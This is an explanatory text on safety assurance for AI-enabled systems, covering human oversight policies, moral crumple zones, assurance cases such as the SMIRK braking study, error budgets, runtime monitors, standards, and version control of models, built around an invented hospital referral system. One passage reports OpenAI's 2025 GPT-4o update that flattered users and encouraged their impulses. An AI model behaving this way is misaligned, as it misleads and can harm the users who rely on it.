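Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green's first objection is that evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. One practical reason, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

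His second objection follows from the first. If a policy promises that a person will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm without fixing it, and the public gets a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because the judges could still disagree with it. The promise also gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man whom facial recognition software had misidentified, the police chief blamed poor detective work.

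Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm. An agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and that evidence supported any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's first objection for quick, repeated approvals, but support it less well for experts who form their own judgment first. The second objection depends on the first, because there is nothing wrong with accepting an imperfect tool if people catch most of its errors. Suppose the hospital's board approved the referral software because "a nurse reviews every booking". If nobody had measured the nurse's catch rate, the board wouldn't know whether it had accepted 388 errors a month or more than 800.

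### Moral crumple zones

A human overseer may take the blame when a system over which she had little control fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the overseer protects the reputation of the technology, and often of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks and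 the designers had left out a water-level display.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, shows how certification can also shift blame onto the human operator. Under the rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, especially when automation has given them little practice. But if the autopilot has met its standard, only the pilot can be blamed. Elish raises the same concern about the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

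Elish doesn't deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, but objects to blaming them as if nobody else had controlled what they could see and do. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed this way, and Elish gives a case where they weren't. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

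The nurse is less well protected than those technicians. A delayed cancer diagnosis might also come to light slowly, which would leave time to examine the software. But the record would show that she approved that letter, and the patient's file wouldn't include the 9,999 others she handled that month, so it would be easy to say that she should have read it more carefully.

### Designing oversight that works

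Gaube and colleagues accept many of these criticisms, including the danger that oversight creates an "illusion of control". They propose designing oversight as carefully as any other safety measure and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide the work into three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Overseers in different layers also need to share information with each other.

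At the hospital, the nurse would correct a letter. An engineer at the integrator would see that she had corrected 30 similar ones and would fix the cause. If the engineer did nothing, a compliance officer could suspend the software for cancer referrals. Without the engineer and the officer, the nurse would keep correcting the same mistake every month and would miss 40% of the cases each time.

The framework includes a template for recording who oversees what, what they can see, and when they should step in. Working in small teams, Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people had overlapping duties and might each leave a problem to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but nobody has yet compared error rates with and without the template. Gaube and colleagues also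 concede that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems with many interacting agents, and that what those systems can do would need to be limited before anyone deploys them.

In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose that developers write human oversight into a product's requirements, alongside security and privacy. An analyst first describes how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see. The analyst then describes each person's role, including their authority and how they interact with the system. Comparing the system with each role reveals mismatches, which are possible responsibility gaps, and the analyst writes requirements to close them.

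One example is software that suggests changes to legal contracts. A paralegal has to approve each change but can't see what it is based on, so she is responsible for something she can't check. To fix this, the software must display its sources, its confidence and a short summary of its reasoning, and the paralegal must verify that each change has adequate support. A senior lawyer must also audit the software's logs from time to time.

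Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them students, who each analysed one medical scenario with it and another with a standard method. Two experts then rated the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The average consistency score rose from 3.67 to 4.46, but completeness barely changed (3.63 to 3.67), and the score for how well the reasoning could be followed fell slightly. The method took only about a minute and a half longer. It seems to help people write more consistent requirements, but not to think of many more. The test didn't measure whether the requirements would lead a reviewer to catch more errors.

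Some of the example requirements would also be hard to test, because people could disagree about what counts as "adequate" support. Displaying a summary of the model's reasoning might even make the paralegal too trusting. The hospital could write stricter ones:

- The software shall show the original letter beside the proposed urgency.
- Changing an urgency shall take no more clicks than accepting it.
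- Reviewers shall catch at least 60% of planted errors each month. If they don't, the hospital shall give them fewer letters or more time.

The last requirement matters most because it measures the result. It also makes the hospital responsible for fixing a low catch rate, which it could otherwise blame on the nurse.

### When a human check adds safety

A human check is most likely to improve safety when the reviewer has access to information that the software doesn't. A nurse reviewing a referral, for example, can read the original letter or phone the referring doctor about a missing page. She also needs time to do this, the authority to change the result, and a way to get recurring mistakes fixed. She is better suited to reviewing rare, serious decisions than thousands of small ones.

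A check by the nurse mainly shifts blame to her when she has only a few seconds per letter, sees only what the software shows her, and faces complaints if she slows things down. Suppose the hospital can pay for 167 hours of review a month. If she spent one minute on each of the 10,000 letters and caught 10% of the errors, 873 would remain, all in letters she had approved. If she spent five minutes on each letter in the targeted fifth, 563 would remain, and only 272 of those would be in letters she had read. The hospital could mark the other 8,000 letters as sorted by software without individual review, so that nobody could later claim a nurse had checked them.

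## Building an assurance case for the whole system

Before the invented hospital starts using its referral software, somebody should show that the components, the automatic checks and the nurse together make it safe enough. The usual way is to write an assurance case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes an assurance case for safety as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

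A claim in an assurance case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at most 200 letters a month get the wrong urgency". The evidence consists of test results, measurements and records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower, testable ones. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and assumptions noted at the side.

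The general-purpose model's 97% accuracy would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show that the hospital's system is safe. It applies only when the model's inputs are right, and it doesn't show which patients the errors affect or whether anyone catches them. Hawkins and colleagues argue that safety has meaning for a learned component only within the wider system and its setting. For example, models that predict which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care are very sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with how many beds are free. The same model could therefore work well in one hospital and badly in another.

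### AMLAS and SACE

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build the part of the case that concerns a learned component. They start with safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable. They might base that on how well the existing system performs, on a published standard, or on the views of people who know the work. The method then has six stages:

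1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet. They can ask less of it if ordinary software backs it up or a person checks its output, but they have to allow for automation bias.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into something measurable. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit on the size of the box that the model draws around each pedestrian.
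3. **Data management.** They specify, collect and check the data, and keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model and test it on the internal test data.
5. **Model verification.** Testers use the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the model into the full system and test the two together.

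Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six arguments make up the component's safety case. After a bad result, the engineers can return to any earlier stage. If the hospital's general-purpose model failed on letters about children, for instance, the developers might need more such letters or a different requirement.

AMLAS assumes that the team already has the right requirements for the whole system. A team could complete all six stages and still have a model that meets the wrong requirement. A companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), addresses this. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage process for building a safety case for a whole system, in which engineers derive the requirements by analysing the system in its surroundings. SACE is for systems that can make decisions without direct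 human control, in settings that are complex but known. The hospital's workflow roughly fits that description, but it might not if a new clinic started sending a kind of letter that nobody had tested.

### The safety case for SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. The case covers only a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

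When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the model's answer. Its main part is a second model that compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the cage rejects the image and the car doesn't brake.

The researchers identified two hazards. The car could fail to detect a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal unless the driver braked. It could also brake for something harmless, which they call "ghost braking". This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. They therefore required SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent.

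They then turned this into numerical requirements for the pedestrian recognition component. They took the 93% in the table below from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in tests that it suited SMIRK. Engineers from a company that had not trained the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians in these images were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

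| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model alone made too many false detections. The cage solved this problem, but it also rejected images of real pedestrians, and the number missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

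Borg and colleagues wrote SMIRK's requirement about five-image sequences as a limit of 1%, but tested it against a limit of 3%. The result in the verification test was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit, so their conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements is doubtful.

The average miss rate is also misleading because most of the extra misses involved one figure. The cage caused about 2,760 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and about 2,550 of them were of the construction worker, possibly because his clothes looked too different from those in the training data. If the three figures appeared equally often at close range, SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of his close-range images, above the 7% limit. This matters because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road.

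The researchers then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked every time, but the car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and braking barely reduced the car's speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 metres per second to about 3. SMIRK still passed, because it was required to brake, not to avoid every collision.

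Borg and colleagues admit many gaps in their case. The cage was so unreliable within 10 metres that they turned off its anomaly detection at that range. The model did worse with partly hidden pedestrians and distant children. All the tests ran in a simulator that used the same radar signature for every pedestrian. The case also excludes deliberate attacks, and they don't know how the argument would change if SMIRK shared a car with other driver-assistance systems, as it would in practice.

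The researchers' industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The researchers therefore removed most of the information about which partner had done what, and they accept that this makes the work less trustworthy. In a real product, the same omission would also make accountability harder, because nobody outside the project could tell who had made a mistaken claim.

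### An error budget for the hospital

An error budget sets a limit on a system's errors and works out how each part will help to meet it. Suppose the hospital decides that at most 200 letters a month, or 2%, may get the wrong urgency. Using the earlier invented figures, the budget looks like this:

| After this step | Wrong urgencies left | What the hospital has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, retriever and general-purpose model | 970 | The components' accuracies hold for its own letters |
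| Quality gates | 485 | The gates catch half of the errors, and staff correct all of those |
| Nurse's review of every letter | 194 | She catches 60% of the errors that the gates missed |

The total of 194 meets the target, but only if the gates and the nurse tend to miss different cases. If she missed more than 41% of the errors that reach her, instead of 40%, the hospital would exceed its limit. In the worst case, the gates also miss every error she would miss, and 388 errors remain. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, even a correlation of 0.03 between the two checks would be too high.

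The result also depends on the other assumptions. If staff corrected only 80% of the errors the gates caught, 582 would reach the nurse and 233 would remain after her review. If she also changed 1% of the correct urgencies to wrong ones, she would add more than 90 errors.

Reviewing every letter also takes longer than sorting them all by hand. If the nurse instead read a targeted fifth of the letters, which again contained 70% of the remaining errors, she would need only 167 hours but would leave about 281 errors.

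A better plan might be to prevent more errors at the start. If the general-purpose model recovered from 40% of bad inputs, as in an earlier example, the workflow would produce 690 wrong urgencies instead of 970. The gates would reduce that to 345, and the targeted review would reduce it to about 200. The hospital would then be right at its limit while using a fifth of the nurse's time, and any further improvement would give it some margin.

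Every wrong urgency also counts the same in a single total, so the hospital could add a stricter limit for the worst errors. For example, it could set a limit of 10 letters a month (0.1%) in which the software marks a suspected cancer as routine.

### How many tests the hospital needs

Suppose the hospital tests the whole process, including the gates and the nurse, on $n$ letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. For this chance to be at most 5%, the hospital needs

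$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To support a claim of an error rate below 2% at 95% confidence, a team needs 149 independent tests with no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

A system that only just met the target would almost certainly fail this test. At a true error rate of 1.94%, or 194 errors a month, the chance of getting through 149 letters without an error is only about 5%. The hospital could use a larger sample and allow some errors, but it would still need a system that is clearly better than the target. A system with a true rate of 1% would pass a test of 1,000 letters that allowed up to 12 errors about four times in five. At 1.94%, the hospital would need more than 140,000 letters, over a year's supply, to have even a 50% chance of showing that the rate was below 2%.

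The formula also assumes that the test letters are independent and representative. If 150 letters came from one clinic that used the same template for all of them, they would provide little evidence about other clinics. SMIRK's 208,884 images have a similar weakness, because many are consecutive frames from the same scene and they show only three pedestrians. Its 25 complete scenarios are more varied, but even 25 perfect results from a random sample would only support a failure rate below about 11%, and the researchers chose these scenarios to cover every pair of test conditions instead of sampling at random.

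A claim that the software marks fewer than 0.1% of suspected tumours as routine would need 3,000 test letters about suspected tumours. If the hospital received 300 of those a month, collecting them would take ten months. It could use old letters instead, provided that the way doctors write them hadn't changed much. Somebody also has to decide the right urgency for each test letter. At four minutes a letter, this would take a clinician 200 hours, and twice that in total if two clinicians had to judge each one.

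### Runtime assurance

Testing can't cover everything that might happen in use, so engineers can also add protection that works while the system runs. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether an AI component is operating within set limits, and a simpler component takes over if it isn't. The simpler component may perform worse, but engineers can verify it much more thoroughly. They then have to show that the monitor detects trouble in time and that the simpler component is safe, which may be easier than showing that the AI never makes a dangerous mistake.

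*ACCESS* (2024) argues that engineers need to move some safety work on robots and autonomous systems from development to operation. In its example, the researchers produced and formally verified a mathematical model for an underwater vehicle with a safety controller.

The hospital could limit its software to typed letters in English from clinics whose letters it had already tested. A monitor would send all other letters to a short program that checked for warning symptoms. The program would put letters with these symptoms at the front of the nurse's queue and leave the rest for staff to sort by hand. If 5% of letters fell outside the limits, staff would spend about 33 hours a month sorting 500 letters.

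A monitor can only enforce limits it can measure. If the model marked a clearly typed letter about a suspected tumour as routine, the letter would fall within all of these limits and the simpler program would never process it. The hospital would still need its gates and the nurse to catch that error.

The substitute also has to be safe. When SMIRK's cage rejects an image, the car doesn't brake, so the driver has to deal with whatever is ahead. This may be acceptable if the driver is paying attention, but it wouldn't work in a driverless car. The hospital's problem is easier because most letters can safely wait a few hours for a person to read them.

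### The state of technical standards

Many of the standards for arguing that AI is safe are new or unfinished. The most general is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Runtime assurance with a simple substitute is an example of the second. The report describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements.

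Its successor, TS 22440, will set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains requirements that engineers should use alongside existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and that it considers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives worked examples, and the comment period for its draft closed in April 2026.

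ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, in December 2024. While it was still in preparation, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that its scope emphasised arguing safety in an assurance case. SMIRK's developers also used a draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. This approach suits learned components well because their developers expect them to make some errors.

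The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 for trustworthy AI systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent.

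ED-324, a separate engineering standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, is running late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay isn't very surprising, since *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

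### When the integrator can't inspect the model

AMLAS calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items. SMIRK's developers could supply all of them because they had trained the model themselves, from scratch, on data they had generated. The hospital's integrator doesn't have the general-purpose model, its training data or the record of how it was made. AMLAS also focuses on models trained for a specific task with labelled examples, so parts of it would fit a general-purpose model poorly even if the provider shared everything.

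Under EASA's approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use, a tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, the integrator would need less evidence about the model if clinicians judged every letter independently. The hospital doesn't have the resources for that, so the integrator needs good evidence about the model's behaviour.

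The integrator can collect much of the evidence for an assurance case without looking inside the model. It could state what the model has to do in this workflow, test the model on private letters that the provider is very unlikely to have used in training, and report the results separately for each type of cancer. It could also put ordinary checks around the model. This evidence would apply only to the version tested, so the integrator would have to renew the case after an update.

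An integrator testing the model from outside can count errors on the letters it has, but without knowing the training data it can't easily predict which other letters will cause errors. It can reasonably respond by making a narrower claim. "The software is safe for typed letters from these 12 clinics, with these checks" is much easier to support than "the model is good at medical triage".

Suppliers could also each write a case for their own part. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes complex systems in which each component usually has its own safety arguments. To combine the suppliers' cases, the integrator would have to check each supplier's assumptions against the other suppliers' guarantees. For example, the model provider might assume complete clinical facts, while the reader model's supplier might guarantee only 98% accuracy. Each case could be sound, but the combination would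 still have a gap. Suppliers may also hesitate to write such cases, judging by SMIRK's industrial partners.

### Confirmation bias

A team that sets out to prove its system safe may notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this tendency, confirmation bias, among the published criticisms of assurance cases. Other critics say the method gives too little guidance on writing good arguments and captures uncertainty poorly.

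The SMIRK case shows why the objection is serious, even though its researchers took sensible precautions. The engineers who tested the model had no part in developing it, and the researchers kept a log of its known errors. When the model was slightly less accurate for children, they examined those results more closely. They still concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement, despite the looser limit for image sequences and the high miss rate for the construction worker. Neither problem needs bad faith to explain it, since it is easy to stop looking once the averages are acceptable.

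But readers can find both problems because the researchers published their requirements, results and reasoning. Without a written case, a company might announce only that its system had passed its tests. An assurance case therefore works best when someone with no stake in the launch is assigned to find flaws in it and has enough access to do so. That person would look for the groups with the worst results and for limits that changed during testing.

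Before testing, the hospital could also write down what result would prove its case wrong, such as the nurse catching fewer than 59% of the planted errors that get past the gates. If she caught only 50%, about 243 wrong urgencies a month would remain. Before using the system, the hospital would then have to improve it or openly accept a higher limit.

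## Managing changes to components that others control

An assurance case applies only to the versions that somebody tested, but all three organisations in the invented hospital example can change components afterwards. Even a change that improves one component can make the whole workflow worse.

### Why a local improvement can harm the whole

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much all the others matter. They call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

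Suppose the hospital's reader model understates the duration of symptoms by 20%, and the integrator has adjusted the prompt until the urgency ratings are right. If somebody then corrects the reader model, the prompt will compensate for an error that no longer exists, and the software will mark too many letters urgent. Teams also sometimes add a small model to correct another model's output. Sculley and colleagues warn that when several of these corrections build on one another, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

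The integrator could solve the hospital's problem by adjusting the prompt again. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines a version that is harder to fix, called a self-defeating improvement. An upstream model gets better on its own test, but a downstream model gets worse on its test, even after developers retrain the downstream model.

Suppose two models check 100 letters that all describe a suspected tumour, and the software flags a letter if either model does. The first model misses 30 letters and the second misses 20. Their misses are independent, so the software misses only 6. The first model's supplier then releases a better version that misses only 20, but they are the same 20 that the second model misses, so the software now misses 20. A new rule for combining the two answers wouldn't help, because the models now agree on every letter.

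Wu and colleagues also analysed a simple chain in which a downstream model $w$ works from the output of an upstream model $v$. Compared with the best possible system, the chain's extra error is the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger}\circ v)-\ell(w^{*})}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger}_{H}\circ v)-\ell(w^{\dagger}\circ v)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^{\dagger}_{H}\circ v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

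Here $\ell$ is the expected error, $w^{*}$ is the best possible downstream model, $w^{\dagger}$ is the best one that works from $v$'s output, and $w^{\dagger}_{H}$ is the best of the type the developers have chosen to train. An update to $v$ can increase any of the terms. The upstream term grows if the new output leaves out information required for $w$'s predictions. The approximation term grows if $w$ is too simple to use the better output, and the estimation term grows if learning to use it takes more examples than the developers have.

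The researchers then tested software that finds cars and pedestrians in pairs of camera images. One model compares the two images to estimate distances, and other models use its estimates. A different training method cut the distance model's error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, one car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new distance model was worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

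A pedestrian detector lost more with the new distance model, falling from 34.42 to 27.64. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, and when the researchers trained the detector only on pedestrians at that range, it did better with the new model than with the old one. It therefore helps to know which term has grown before giving up on an update.

Those models are now old, and the loss for cars was small, but newer systems have the same problem. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that adjusts itself while in use. One configuration accepted seven changes at once, each of which was safe on its own. It had previously been better at recognising fakes than real images, but afterwards it recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of adjustment didn't restore the earlier balance.

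### The search index that no longer matched

The clearest example from a deployed system is the nine-day retriever failure in the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected. A company's retriever used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. The company had indexed its documents with this model, and the retriever's query encoder applied the same model to each question. A question's list can be compared with a document's list only if the same model produced both.

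A scheduled job rebuilt the index with a different embedding model (text-embedding-3-small instead of text-embedding-ada-002), but nobody updated the query encoder. The average similarity between questions and the documents retrieved for them fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever kept returning its usual number of documents. The language model kept writing answers from this irrelevant material until a user complained.

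Neither embedding model was broken, and the new one might have worked better if the company had used it for both jobs. Testing either part alone would have found nothing wrong. The hypothetical hospital would process about 3,000 letters in nine days. If the retriever found the wrong guideline for all of them and the general-purpose model still got 40% right, 1,800 patients would get the wrong urgency rating, compared with about 210 normally.

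This failure is easy to prevent once somebody has thought of it. The integrator could store the embedding model's name with the index and block searches if the retriever's model has a different name. An alarm on average similarity would also have detected the drop on the first day.

### When a provider changes its model or product

The company in that incident could at least inspect its own indexing job, but customers of a model provider often learn of a change only when their results get worse.

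In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

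A service can also get worse while the model and its name stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The fault also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where it reached at most 0.18% of requests.

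Another fault came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a bug. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug that it had masked. The company's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems in 2026 with its coding agent and a toolkit that other developers use to build agents. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default, and Anthropic restored the old one on April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some long sessions. On April 16, Anthropic added an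 instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had found no problem with it. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Before Anthropic published this explanation, Fortune (2026) reported that customers were angry. None of the three changes affected firms that sent requests directly to the model, because the changes were in the software around it. The hospital's integrator would be protected in the same way if it wrote its own prompt and set its own reasoning effort.

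These accounts are probably reliable about what went wrong, since the companies had little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes. They include less information about the consequences. Anthropic counted affected requests, but neither company measured the harm to customers' products.

### Testing a new version

The usual first defence is to pin versions, which means specifying the exact version of each component so that it changes only when somebody decides to change it. The integrator should pin the general-purpose model and also the prompt, the embedding model and any setting that has a default.

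Before moving to a new version, the integrator runs it on a regression set, a collection of old cases with agreed answers. The cases should come from the hospital, because a provider's tests may measure something else. Suppose a new general-purpose model is right 98% of the time when its inputs are right, up from 97%, but recovers from only 10% of bad inputs instead of 40%. A provider that tested it on clean inputs would see an improvement. At the hospital, the overall accuracy would be

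$$0.931 \times 0.98 + 0.069 \times 0.10 = 0.919,$$

and the number of wrong urgencies would rise from about 690 a month to about 810.

It is best to compare the versions letter by letter. Suppose that on 1,000 letters, the new version corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes but makes 40 new ones. If the versions were equally good, those 60 letters should split roughly evenly. The standard test gives

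$$z = \frac{40-20}{\sqrt{40+20}} = 2.6,$$

and chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. If the integrator had instead tested each version on a different 1,000 letters, a drop from 93% to 91% could easily have been chance.

The model may give different answers to the same letter, so the integrator should run the old version twice to see how often its answers change. A clinician should then read the new mistakes, because correcting twenty letters about sore knees wouldn't make up for missing one more tumour. The test set should therefore include many of the kinds of letter where mistakes are most dangerous, along with any letters that caused past failures.

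The next step is to run both versions on live letters while the scheduler acts only on the old version's output. If they disagree on 3% of letters, a nurse would have 300 to check in a month, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. This comparison takes little work and can find new mistakes, but it can't reveal letters that both versions get wrong. The integrator also has to keep the new version's output out of patients' records, where the reader model might read it.

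### Releasing it and going back

After that, the integrator can release the new version in stages, starting with perhaps 5% of letters. This limits the damage from a serious fault but may not reveal a rare one. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, would affect only about four of the 500 letters in the first month. Anthropic's 2025 faults reached users even though it already released changes to small groups first. After the 2026 problems, it promised longer trial periods, broader tests and more gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

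Making one change at a time also helps, because if something breaks, the integrator can tell which change to undo. When several changes have to go out together, the integrator needs to test them in combination as well as individually.

The hospital should write its rollback rule before the release, while nobody is under pressure to defend the new version. For example, the rule could require the integrator to restore the old version if the share of letters marked urgent stays outside its normal range for two days, or if the software marks any planted cancer letter as routine. The rule should name the person who decides and let that person act without the integrator's agreement. Rolling back also means restoring everything that changed together, such as an index and its query encoder, and re-sorting any letters the faulty version handled.

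The hospital can't roll back a change on the provider's servers, so it needs either a second model that the integrator has already tested or enough staff to sort letters by hand. It also needs a way to notice unannounced changes. The integrator could run the same 200 letters through the system every night and compare the results with earlier ones. This would reveal a collapse like the one in the retriever incident by the next morning, though a 3% drop would take longer to distinguish from chance.

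Planned changes are easier to handle if suppliers have agreed to give notice. If the hospital needs a month to run both versions and another month for a staged release, 30 days' notice is too short and 90 is reasonable. The notice should cover new defaults and the retirement of old versions as well as new models. The integrator should also warn people who informally depend on the output, such as the manager who plans staffing from the number of urgent letters.

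### What pinning costs

Sculley and colleagues mention two drawbacks of pinning. A frozen version goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain several versions at once. A pinned model also keeps its known weaknesses. If the provider releases a version that is better at ignoring instructions hidden in a letter, the hospital remains exposed until it updates.

Freezing one component while others change causes failures of its own. Search indexes that went stale after a model or data change were the most common problem in Paul and Nandy's collection, accounting for 16 of the 150 incidents. An out-of-date guideline library could be just as harmful in the hospital, even if the integrator had tested it carefully.

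Pinning a model version only postpones change, because customers have to move by a set date when the provider retires that version. A hospital that had skipped four versions would then face all of their differences at once, and would find it harder to work out which difference had caused a problem.

Pinning is still the better default for anything that affects urgency, as long as each pin has an expiry date. The integrator could review the general-purpose model every three months. Security fixes need to be installed sooner. A fix to the scheduler's ordinary code should leave bookings unchanged, so the integrator could install it after a short test. A new model could change any urgency rating, even if the provider released it for security reasons, so it needs testing on the full regression set. During that testing, the hospital could reduce the risk by limiting what the old model's output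 can trigger.

### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators face a similar choice between freezing a product and letting it change unchecked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Significant changes generally require a new application, which suits software poorly when developers keep retraining it.

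In 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in an application for the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should contain three parts:

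1. a description of each planned change
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with criteria for success set in advance
3. an assessment of the risks and benefits of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

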